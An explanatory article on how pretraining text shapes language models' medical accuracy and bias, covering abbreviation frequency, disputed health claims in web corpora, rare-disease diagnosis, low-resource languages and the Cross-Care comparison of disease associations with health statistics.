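# How pretraining data causes medical errors and bias in language models, and what alignment does to them

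## How training text shapes a model's medical answers

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing the probabilities again. Patients now ask these models about symptoms, and clinicians use them to summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Most of the medical content in the answers comes from a large collection of web pages, books and articles that nobody assembled for medical use. Diseases appear in that collection at different rates than in clinics, and few of its authors write like clinicians.

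Pretraining data can make a model's medical answers brittle or biased. An answer is brittle if it changes when someone rewords the question without changing its medical content. It is biased if it depends on the patient's race, sex or other group without a medical reason. Before releasing a model, developers train it further to make it helpful and safe, and sometimes again on medical material. Whether this later training removes the errors or only hides them depends on what each stage does.

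### From raw text to a medical model

The first stage, pretraining, is by far the largest. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe it for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has published in full. They trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally trained them to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. It has still had some training on instructions and worked reasoning, because the 100 billion tokens included both.

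Alignment follows pretraining, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts with good responses, and it learns to predict the responses token by token, just as in pretraining. Preference optimisation instead uses comparisons between answers. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical models, describes the classic version, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from the rankings to score answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For reasoning, many developers replace the learned score with a rule-based check, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out a chain of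 thought, gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is right.

Developers can adapt a model to medicine at any of these points. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options. EHR-R1 was given continued pretraining on 3.5 million patient records. MedFound was trained with DPO to bring it closer to experts' preferences, and AlphaMed was trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice clinical questions, with no worked reasoning to imitate. Very often a stronger "teacher" model writes the training answers, a practice known as distillation.

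The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the Korean company NAVER built from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, which had already been through alignment. NAVER trained separate specialist models for open-ended exam questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis, and conversations with patients or clinicians, then merged them into one. The first three earned rewards for matching a reference answer. Conversations have no single right answer, so another model graded them against a list of criteria. On HealthBench Hard, a test of open-ended health conversations, the score rose from 22.95 to 41.87 when the model answered without written reasoning, while scores on multiple-choice exams held steady or improved slightly.

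All of this took roughly 100,000 training examples, whereas a typical pretraining run uses trillions of tokens. So little text is unlikely to have rewritten everything the base model had absorbed about thousands of diseases, although the ratio doesn't prove this, because a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. *Sage-Med* (2026), which reports on a medical model for text and images, supports this view. It found that the choice of starting model still affected the level of medical ability reached after adaptation.

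### Why the best predictor copies the text

A model learns the frequencies in its training text because of the pretraining objective. The loss at each position is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

Take an invented disease. The training text contains 100 descriptions of patients who have it, and in 80 of them the patient belongs to group X. In the world, group X makes up only 40 of every 100 patients. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "X" when a case description reaches the word for the patient's group. Its average loss on these texts is

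L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8. The loss is about 0.50 at that value and about 0.84 at q = 0.4, the true share. Training would therefore move a model that began with the true share away from it, because the true share predicts the text worse.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) express the average loss in general form as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. This divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they match. The formula has no term that refers to patients. They note that the resulting probabilities suit a task only when the training data represent that task.

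Real models come close to this ideal in at least one respect. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, meaning that when about 70% of a model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. They argue that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its loss with a simple adjustment, which pretraining should already have found. The test questions covered general knowledge and mathematics, so the result supports the mechanism, but the study did not test calibration on questions about disease.

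A model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so the same model can give the right statistic and still write skewed cases. After "a national survey found that the share of patients from group X was", the best prediction may well be 40%, because reports of surveys contain that number. After "write a typical case of", the model may describe a patient from group X eight times in ten. A test that asks only for the statistic will miss this skew.

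The way a program picks tokens can make the skew worse. If it always picks the most likely token, 80% becomes 100%, and every case it writes has a patient from group X. A common setting called "temperature" can have a milder effect. It raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is two, so 0.8 becomes 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Developers have a reason to favor likely tokens, even though in this example it leaves fewer patients from other groups. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) explains that cutting off unlikely tokens improves the quality of generated text but reduces its diversity.

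Reinforcement learning can also sharpen the probabilities. Xie and colleagues argue that it keeps moving probability towards whatever earns slightly more reward, and that DPO has a similar effect. In their experiments on a small Qwen model, both methods made confidence a poorer guide to correctness, while supervised fine-tuning cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034. But supervised fine-tuning can still leave the skew in place, because it matches the frequencies of its own examples. If 80% of those describe group X, the model will settle at 80% again.

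There is also a simple reason preference training might leave the skew unchanged. In a common set-up, the developer rewards good answers and penalises departures from the starting model. In the ideal solution, the new odds between two answers equal the old odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight of the penalty. If a rater finds a case about a patient from group X exactly as good as one about anybody else, d is zero and the odds stay at four to one. A rater who sees one well-written case at a time has no reason to mark it down, because the skew is visible only across many cases.

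### The rate in a group and the group's share of patients

So far, "the true share" has meant the share of a disease's patients who belong to a group. Prevalence is the share of a group's members who have the disease. Studies of bias often conflate the two, but a group can make up most of a disease's patients and still have a lower prevalence than another group.

Suppose a town has 10,000 people. Group A makes up 60% of the population, and 10% of its members have a disease. Group B makes up 2%, and 20% of its members have the disease. Group A then has 600 patients and group B has 40, so A has 15 times as many patients even though a member of B is twice as likely to be ill. If 10% of the remaining 3,800 people also have the disease, the town has 1,020 patients, about 59% of them from A and 4% from B.

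By Bayes' rule, a group's share of the patients equals its rate times its share of the population, divided by the rate in the whole population. Whether a model should reproduce the rate or the share of patients depends on the task. A model that writes practice cases for students should make about one patient in 25 a member of B, if the cases are to resemble the town. A model that estimates the risk for a particular member of B should start from 20%, before it considers symptoms. Anyone who calls that model biased for giving B the higher risk has mistaken a rate for a share. Anyone who cites B's higher rate to defend a model that puts a B patient in half its practice cases has made the opposite mistake.

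A co-occurrence count, the number of times a disease and a group appear near each other in text, measures neither the disease's rate within the group nor the group's share of patients. Researchers may write about a group because its rate is unusual, and those papers can push the count far higher than the group's share of patients would suggest. Writers also tend to leave out what they take for granted, so a majority group may go unnamed in most of the cases that concern it. Anyone comparing text with health statistics, as the Cross-Care project does, has to specify which of the two quantities they mean.

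### Routes from text to error

The invented disease illustrates skewed association. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (Keeling, 2023) gives an example from outside medicine. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, completed "two Muslims walked into a" with violent language in 66 of 100 trials, and the usual explanation is that "Muslim" and violent words often occur together in its training text. In the paper's medical example, a hospital fine-tunes a model to predict violence from its notes. Words such as "resist" and "non-compliant" appear more often in the records of Black patients in the United States. If part of this difference comes from clinicians' attitudes, the model may overpredict violence for Black patients, because pretraining has already tied those words to violence. This could happen even if the hospital's data contain every group in the right numbers, and adding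 more records from the same clinicians would not help.

Other errors come from text that is rare or missing. Keeling calls the result "semantic haze", a coarse representation of subjects that the training text covers thinly. BERT, an early Google model, represents the names of countries in the Global South as more similar to one another than "United States" is to the names of other countries, as if it had less information to distinguish them. A model could represent a disease just as coarsely if people discuss it mainly in one region or under a local name. Attempts to clean the text can make the problem worse. One large web collection excluded pages containing words from a list of obscenities, and because the list included a slang term that gay men use, the filter risked removing whole LGBTQ+ websites.

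A model can also learn false claims that many pages repeat. If 30 pages assert that a remedy works and 10 deny it in otherwise identical wording, the loss is lowest when the model gives the assertion a probability of 75%. The surrounding text may help the model tell a medical journal from a sales page, but training rewards it only for imitating each of them well. A page that debunks a myth usually has to state it first, which adds another copy of the myth to the training data.

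Drug names also contain patterns that a model can learn. Most drugs ending in "-olol" are beta blockers, which slow the heart, so a model can predict much of what is written about a drug from the ending alone. This shortcut is useful to models and students, but it fails with stanozolol, an anabolic steroid. A model that relies on the ending will give the same answers on nearly every real prescription as one that has learned about each drug, which is why some researchers test models with invented drug names.

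Finally, textbooks and exams repeat the same presentations so often that a model may give the usual answer even after an examiner has changed the decisive detail. In the extreme case, the training data contains the test question itself, which researchers call contamination. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) searched their 600,361 medical training examples for overlap with their planned tests and removed 4,197. Almost all of these came from public question sets, which medical developers use routinely. The KMed team found a related problem in the published cases they used. Some case descriptions included the final diagnosis or confirmatory test results, although the model was supposed to work out the diagnosis from the description, so the team had another model rewrite the set.

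*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces biases in judgement to a model's architecture and alignment as well as its pretraining data. The order in which a prompt lists its options can sway an answer because of how the network processes sequences, regardless of its training text. During alignment, human raters who share a bias can reward answers that reflect it.

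### What later training can do to a failure

Later training can preserve, mask or remove an association that the base model learned, or add a failure that the base model did not have. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes with a single test of the finished model. They also need results from the base model and from variations of the test.

| Outcome | Base model | Later model, ordinary test | Later model, other wordings, languages and tasks, or its internal activity |
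|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Association present | Present, about as strong | Present |
| Masked | Present | Absent | Present in at least one |
| Removed | Present | Absent | Absent in all |
| Newly added | Absent in comparable tests | Usually present | Present in at least one |

If alignment has only masked the model's association between the invented disease and group X, the model might give a careful answer with the right figures when asked in English which group the disease affects. When asked in Spanish for 100 practice cases, it might still make 80 of the patients members of group X. Researchers could say the association had been removed if about 40 of the patients were in group X in every language and format they tried, and if they found no trace of the old association inside the model. Even then, the claim would apply only to the tests they ran. Song and colleagues report that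 biases developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge in another, so a claim of removal based on one style of question deserves little trust.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a harmful association without changing the model's most likely answer. If the probability of an answer reflecting that association rises from 80% to 95%, a study that records only the most likely answer will show no change. Recording the probabilities, or drawing many samples, would show the increase.

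New failures, those that fine-tuning introduces, are the hardest to establish. A base model may do badly on a question because it does not recognise it as a question, so the comparison has to use a format that both models can handle, such as the probabilities of fixed completions. The failure may also already have been present in the base model and only become visible after fine-tuning. Cross-tuning, in which researchers give different base models the same fine-tuning data and give the same base model different fine-tuning data, can help to distinguish new failures from existing ones. Some new failures are clear without it. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues fine-tuned six models on medical data, four of them lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on a test of following instructions. The KMed report cites an earlier project, ConRub-Med, in which training on graded conversations raised a model's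 score on HealthBench Hard from 9.46 to 33.17 but lowered its score on a difficult medical exam from 22.41 to 17.55.

### Why closed data hides the cause

Ideally, a researcher would show that a pattern in text caused an error by counting the pattern in the training data, testing the base model, and then training again with the pattern altered. Outsiders can do none of this for the strongest commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

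New laws on disclosing training data have helped less than one might hope. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that California and the European Union require only summaries, and finds the early ones vague. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is typical. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest bracket on the form, and lists broad types such as code, prose and mathematical data, but not medicine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, offered in two configurations as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and synthetic data. Neither document is detailed enough to show how often a disease is mentioned alongside a demographic group.

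When a closed model gives a biased answer, the bias may come from web text, fine-tuning examples, raters' preferences or some combination, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Hidden data can also distort conclusions about the later stages of training. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning worked as well with meaningless rewards as with real ones, apparently because the test material had already appeared in the model's earlier training. A researcher who didn't suspect this would have credited the improvement to reinforcement learning instead of the earlier training.

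Open models allow the full experiment, but they are less capable. The best fully open medical model that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built averaged 54.56% on five medical benchmarks, while MedGemma-27B, a Google model with public weights and undisclosed training data, reached 63.75%. Their own pipeline is not completely open either. The answers in its training set came from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public but whose pretraining text is not, so outsiders cannot inspect the source of any skew in those answers that came from the model.

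## Counting medical language and false claims in training text

When developers publish their training text, researchers can search it for a fact and test whether models trained on it get that fact right. The method comes from research on trivia. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), correctly answered 25% of the questions for which there were about ten such documents and more than 55% of those for which there were about 10,000.

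Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether this pattern appears only because rare facts are harder. First, they gave people the relevant background text. These people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. Second, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and then trained it again after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had had few, because the first model did badly on those too. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model had less training and was slightly worse overall, but a slight general decline would not produce this pattern. These results are good evidence that frequency causes higher accuracy on trivia questions.

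### Estimating how often an abbreviation has its clinical meaning

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) applied the method to the shorthand of hospital notes. Clinicians write "HTN" for hypertension and "AVSS" for "afebrile, vital signs stable". A model that summarises patient records has to read this shorthand, yet few published evaluations check whether it can. The paper cites a review of more than 500 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used real patient data.

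They searched C4 and two larger collections, RedPajama and Dolma. Each was the pretraining text for at least one model they could test: Flan T5 for C4, the first LLaMA models for RedPajama, and OLMo for Dolma.

Counting how often an abbreviation appears is nearly useless, because "CA" can mean cancer or California. The researchers therefore made two estimates. For the first, they counted the documents that contain both the abbreviation and its full form, sampled up to 500 of them, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether the abbreviation had its clinical meaning in each. They then multiplied the share that did by the total number of documents containing both. If 40,000 documents contained both "CA" and "cancer" (an invented figure) and GPT-4o found the clinical meaning in 100 of 500, the estimate would be 8,000.

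The first estimate missed documents that use an abbreviation but never spell it out. Jia and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from all documents containing the abbreviation, again using GPT-4o to judge a sample of up to 500. They used whichever estimate was larger.

The second estimate fails for short abbreviations with many everyday uses. If GPT-4o finds no clinical use in 500 documents, the true share could still be about 0.6%, or as many as 60,000 clinical uses for an abbreviation that occurs in ten million documents. The researchers used only the first estimate for one of their two tests, which is full of such abbreviations. The RedPajama figures are rougher than the others because its search index went offline during the study, so the researchers used the average shares from Dolma and C4 instead.

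### Hospital shorthand and web text

The first test, the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), contains snippets from clinical notes, each with an acronym that has at least two possible meanings. In the original data, a model can score well by always choosing the most common meaning. For example, "PT" stands for physical therapy in 452 snippets and for prothrombin time, a measure of blood clotting, in 22. Jia and colleagues capped each meaning at 50 examples, which left 5,887 examples of 59 acronyms, and asked models to write out the meaning instead of picking from a list.

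CASI's snippets also sometimes reveal the answer. A note may mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and call it an "EC fistula" a line later. The researchers therefore built a second test, MedLingo, with 100 questions that supply as little context as possible. Its abbreviations come from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Because all the notes are from one hospital's intensive care unit, MedLingo partly tests knowledge of local abbreviations.

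On CASI, accuracy rose with estimated frequency. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the collection. It was 0.44 to 0.66 with the raw counts, before GPT-4o filtered out irrelevant documents.

The counts are best read as a measure of how common a term is online, and they do not show that a particular collection taught a particular model. Alpaca, a tuned version of LLaMA, learned from RedPajama, but its accuracy correlated at 0.56 with the RedPajama estimates and at 0.64 with those for Dolma and C4. The borrowed shares may partly explain this. The collections also draw on much of the same web text, and Kandpal and colleagues had already found that a fact common in one tends to be common in the others. Models may also do better on common terms because those terms have fewer competing meanings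 or appear more often in fine-tuning data, and a correlation cannot separate these effects from that of pretraining frequency. Jia and colleagues did not retrain a model without the relevant documents, so the causal argument still rests on the trivia experiment.

A medical term's frequency online is a poor guide to its frequency in a hospital. Across the MedLingo abbreviations, the correlation between frequency in Dolma and frequency in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes was 0.15, which is not statistically significant. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) describes a routine finding that researchers don't write papers about. It appears 10,766 times in the notes but in an estimated 12 documents in Dolma and zero in C4 and RedPajama. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to answer the AVSS question correctly. Terms for conditions that researchers do write about can show the opposite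 pattern. "GBM", for the brain tumour glioblastoma, appears in an estimated 204,479 Dolma documents but only 1,824 times in the notes.

The models' failures correlate closely with how rare the abbreviations are in web text. All the models with open training data failed on 18 of the 100 abbreviations, and those 18 have a median of 22 documents in Dolma. They all passed on 24, which have a median of about 13,600. However, every model got "RUQUS" (right upper quadrant ultrasound) right even though it has only 18 documents, probably because it joins two familiar abbreviations, "RUQ" and "US". Every model got "cc", for "chief complaint", wrong even though it has 2,740, probably because "cc" has more common meanings, such as a copy of an email.

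### Larger models learn rarer terms

The first LLaMA models were all trained on the same text, so comparing them shows the effect of size. Accuracy on MedLingo rose from 54% for the model with 7 billion parameters to 71% for the one with 65 billion, improving first on common terms and then on rarer ones. An estimated 844 documents use "AMA" to mean "advanced maternal age". The two smallest models never got this meaning right, while the 33-billion-parameter model did in 77% of cases and the largest in 94%. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to learn a term if the model is big enough.

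Model size didn't help equally with every abbreviation. "PD" for phosphate dehydrogenase appears in more documents than that, 1,889, yet even the largest model reached only 11%. The likely reason is again competition from more common meanings, here Parkinson's disease and peritoneal dialysis, which aren't captured by counting documents for a single meaning.

Kandpal and colleagues had been more pessimistic about size. Extending the trend for BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. They extrapolated from one family of models, and later models suggest that the estimate was a poor guide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 96% on MedLingo. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size or data, so no one outside the company can say how much of the score comes from scale and how much from better text.

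### Twelve disputed health claims

Web text also contains claims that a model should not learn. Jia and colleagues chose 12 disputed or debunked claims and searched for documents in which a claim's two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appear within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o sorted up to 100 of these documents per claim by whether they support the claim, oppose it or do neither. The claims occurred naturally in the text, unlike those that researchers insert in data-poisoning experiments.

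| Claim | Dolma: supporting share of documents that take a side | Dolma: estimated supporting documents | RedPajama: supporting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% |
| Fluoridated water causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 56% |
| Gerson therapy, a diet regime, treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% |
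| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 35% |
| Masks lower oxygen levels | 29% | 390 | 33% |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 990 | 24% |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 0% |
| 5G causes COVID | 13% | 7,000 | 4% |
| "MMS", a bleach, treats autism | 6% | 120 | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% |

They then tested each claim on four general instruction-tuned models: Alpaca, Flan T5, OLMo Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct. When the question was direct ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?"), 10% of answers supported the claim and 85% denied it. When the question was worded as if the claim were true ("How does X cause Y?"), 31% supported it and 54% denied it. For instance, all four models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but when asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan T5 gave technical-sounding explanations. With four models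 and 12 claims, 10% is about five answers and 31% about 15, so the exact percentages carry little weight.

This looks like masking, but the researchers did not test the base models, so instruction tuning may not have hidden anything. The wording may have an effect with or without tuning. On the web, a page headed "How does chelation treat cancer?" more often comes from someone selling chelation than from someone debunking it, so a model that continues the text in the same way will tend to write as if chelation treats cancer.

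The number of supporting documents did not predict which false claims the models supported. The researchers scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for support, and added up the scores from both kinds of question. When they split the claims into halves by number of supporting documents, Alpaca did worse on the half with fewer (an average of 1.33, against 0.67). When they split the claims by supporting share, the averages followed the expected order, with 0.5 for the lower half and 1.5 for the upper.

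Notorious false claims attract rebuttals. Dolma has an estimated 46,000 documents that tie vaccines to autism, but the same figures imply about 100,000 that reject the link. Few people have bothered to refute magnet therapy for arthritis, which only 330 documents support and some 170 reject. A model learns the proportion of assertions to denials, so the total hardly matters once the training text contains enough of both. None of the three models with open training data denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which have the highest shares of supporting documents in the Dolma column.

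There is little evidence for this explanation, although it sounds plausible. The supporting share had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the models' scores, compared with −0.20 for the raw count. With 12 claims, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The shares also leave out the many documents that GPT-4o could not classify as supporting or opposing a claim.

Jia and colleagues recommend filtering the training text. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, while research papers were the largest single source of clinical abbreviations. But removing whole categories of site would also remove useful text. Seven of the 12 documents that explain "AVSS" came from commercial health sites, and 60 of the 99 sampled documents for "Abx" (antibiotics) came from patient forums. Filtering would have to be done claim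 by claim, which is much harder than filtering by website.

### What medical adaptation changed

Training on hospital notes can teach a model the shorthand that web text lacks, as it did for Me-LLaMA 13B, a Llama 2 model given further pretraining on biomedical papers and MIMIC notes. It scored 84% on MedLingo, against 61% for the Llama 2 model it started from and 73% for a Llama 2 model more than five times its size. The gain was largest on abbreviations that are common in notes and rare online. However, MedLingo's abbreviations also come from MIMIC-IV, so the training notes and the test abbreviations share a hospital. Me-LLaMA's advantage might be smaller on shorthand from other hospitals.

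Other adapted Llama 2 models gained less. Meditron, trained on clinical guidelines and research papers, rose from 73% to 81% in its 70-billion version. The adapted Llama 3 models did not improve on their base models. The small version of OpenBioLLM scored 64%, the same as its base model, and the large version scored 80%, three points below its base model. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that the newest general models no longer benefit from current methods of medical fine-tuning. They may be right, but both Llama 3 comparisons involve OpenBioLLM, whose developers have not disclosed its training data. The study also did not test a Llama 3 model trained on the hospital notes that had helped Llama 2 so much.

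Medical adaptation did not protect models against the disputed claims either. Adapted models supported these claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed the claim, compared with 10% and 31% for general models. The two groups started from different base models, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effect of adaptation.

### Rare diseases

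Medical codes give the cleanest test of how frequency in training text affects accuracy, because nobody can work out an arbitrary code by reasoning. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for the codes of 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Both models got about 9% right. Accuracy was 0.3% on the 40% of terms that database curators had never used to describe a disease, which implies roughly 15% on the rest. On average, a term appears tens of thousands of times in a large archive of biomedical papers, and its code appears about once. As with Dante and Florence, the model has to have seen the term and its code together to link them.

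Diagnosis is less clear-cut, since a model can reason from symptoms. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies and found that models ranked the correct disease first in 43.3% of cases. They did so in 21.7% of cases on a benchmark where more than half the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and in 52.0% on a benchmark where 29% of the diseases are that rare. Rarity cannot fully explain the difference, because scores were far lower on a third benchmark with nearly the same proportion of these diseases as the second. The third benchmark used single case reports, each of a different disease, while the second had several cases per disease.

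In the review, a model fine-tuned for rare diseases correctly identified the disease in 47.6% of cases when it had appeared in the fine-tuning data and in 7.0% when it had not. On the unseen diseases, a system that simply looked up reference material did better, at 13.8%. Fine-tuning had taught the model particular diseases but little about diagnosis in general. Nguyen and colleagues rated every result in the review at high risk of bias, mostly because the test cases may have been in the models' training data. More than half of the results also came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long since outperformed.

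Published cases are also tidier than hospital records. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took 145 patients with confirmed rare diseases from MIMIC-IV and gave models a list of each patient's findings, about 128 on average. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the correct disease first 20% of the time. OpenBioLLM 70B, a related model whose medical fine-tuning had not improved its score on MedLingo, did so 9% of the time. Their base models are not exactly the same, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

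*A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models' medical knowledge simply reflects how often something appears in their training text. The researchers asked six models to list the features of 10,892 rare diseases and compared the lists with expert databases. The overlap was poor throughout and was not meaningfully related to how many people have each disease. They conclude that the results refute the assumption that models "merely mirror web frequency signals".

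That goes too far, because Groza and colleagues measured prevalence among people and did not count documents. Prevalence and document counts can differ as widely as they do for "AVSS". For example, geneticists may write dozens of papers about a syndrome with 50 known patients. The study does show that prevalence is a bad stand-in for exposure, which is also a reason to be careful with the benchmark comparison in the review by Nguyen and colleagues.

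### Languages with little medical text

A disease that is well covered in English may have almost no coverage in Hausa or Yoruba. The studies of this problem compare languages without counting documents, so they support the frequency explanation only indirectly. *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions written in 13 languages. The model answered 68% correctly in French and none in Swahili or Yoruba. It also never replied in Swahili or Yoruba when asked in those languages, so the zeros may reflect poor command of the languages as much as poor medical knowledge.

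Stronger models have closed most of the gap between languages. *HealMed* (2026) compared accuracy in six widely written languages with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Five proprietary models were between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points less accurate in the second group, while Qwen3-32B, the best of the other models overall, was 21.7 points less accurate. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), five models small enough to run locally gave harmful answers to 5% of clinical questions in English and 38% in Hausa. A frontier model gave none in either language. Sickle cell disease was the small models' best topic in English and their worst in Hausa, so they evidently had the knowledge but could not use it when asked in Hausa.

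Other results fit with this. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that four frontier models preserved the meaning of medical texts equally well in languages with a lot of written material and languages with little, although translating a text requires less medical knowledge than answering a question. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, report steady results across ten languages and 4,917 cases. GPT-4o's accuracy in that study was low, however, at 19.9% according to the review by Nguyen and colleagues.

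Medical fine-tuning has a mixed record here. It brought no benefit in the Hausa study. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) found that several medical models, including OpenBioLLM, did worse than their general counterparts on multilingual tests, whereas Google's MedGemma improved in all 12 languages. Training aimed at the languages themselves can help more. Onyame and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked answers that mix English with the patient's language, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the right language. Accuracy rose from zero to 36% in Swahili and 41% in Yoruba, still well below the model's 78% in French. The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, which probably inflates the scores.

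## Comparing disease associations in text, in models and in health statistics

Counts of training text can also show which patients the text associates with a disease. Researchers then need to measure how strongly a model links the disease to each group to see whether it has learned the association, and how common the disease is in each group to see whether the association is true. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) compared all three measures for 89 diseases, six racial and ethnic groups and three genders, using models released before May 2024.

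### Three rankings of the same groups

The text was The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English documents. Two physicians listed keywords for every disease and group, and a program counted how often a disease word and a group word appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of each other. The most-mentioned group was the same at all three distances, so the researchers reported the counts for 250 tokens.

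To rank the groups by a model's associations, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", and filled in each disease and group. They averaged the model's logits over the ten sentences and put the group with the highest average first. The scores reflect only how well each sentence fitted a model's predictions, since the models did not answer any questions.

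The researchers searched for US rates of all 89 diseases, but the sources differed too much in year, area and detail. They used 15 diseases for which the National Health Interview Survey gave comparable, age-adjusted rates, which covered only five of the racial groups and two of the genders. All of the paper's claims about accuracy therefore rest on these 15 diseases. A few of the rates also look wrong. The rate of chronic kidney disease among Indigenous Americans is zero, which is almost certainly a missing value. The rate for "perforated ulcer" is 570 per 10,000 White people, which is plausible for stomach ulcers in general but not for perforated ones.

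### Kendall's tau

Chen and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the same one higher. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then for n groups

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 when the rankings disagree on as many pairs as they agree on. Arthritis gives exactly zero:

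| Group | Mentions with arthritis in The Pile | Rank in text | Cases per 10,000 people | Rank in survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37,163 | 1 | 2,200 | 2 |
| Black | 20,240 | 2 | 2,100 | 3 |
| Asian | 5,154 | 3 | 1,200 | 5 |
| Hispanic | 3,790 | 4 | 1,680 | 4 |
| Indigenous | 2,422 | 5 | 3,060 | 1 |

Five groups make ten pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs, because both put White above Black, Hispanic and Asian, and Black above Hispanic and Asian. They disagree on the other five, which are the four pairs that include the Indigenous group and the pair of Asian and Hispanic. So τ = (5 − 5)/10 = 0.

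Averaged across all 15 diseases, the same calculation gives about −0.05. A model that copied The Pile's racial rankings perfectly would therefore score about zero against the survey, as would a model that ranked the groups at random, so a score near zero is hard to interpret.

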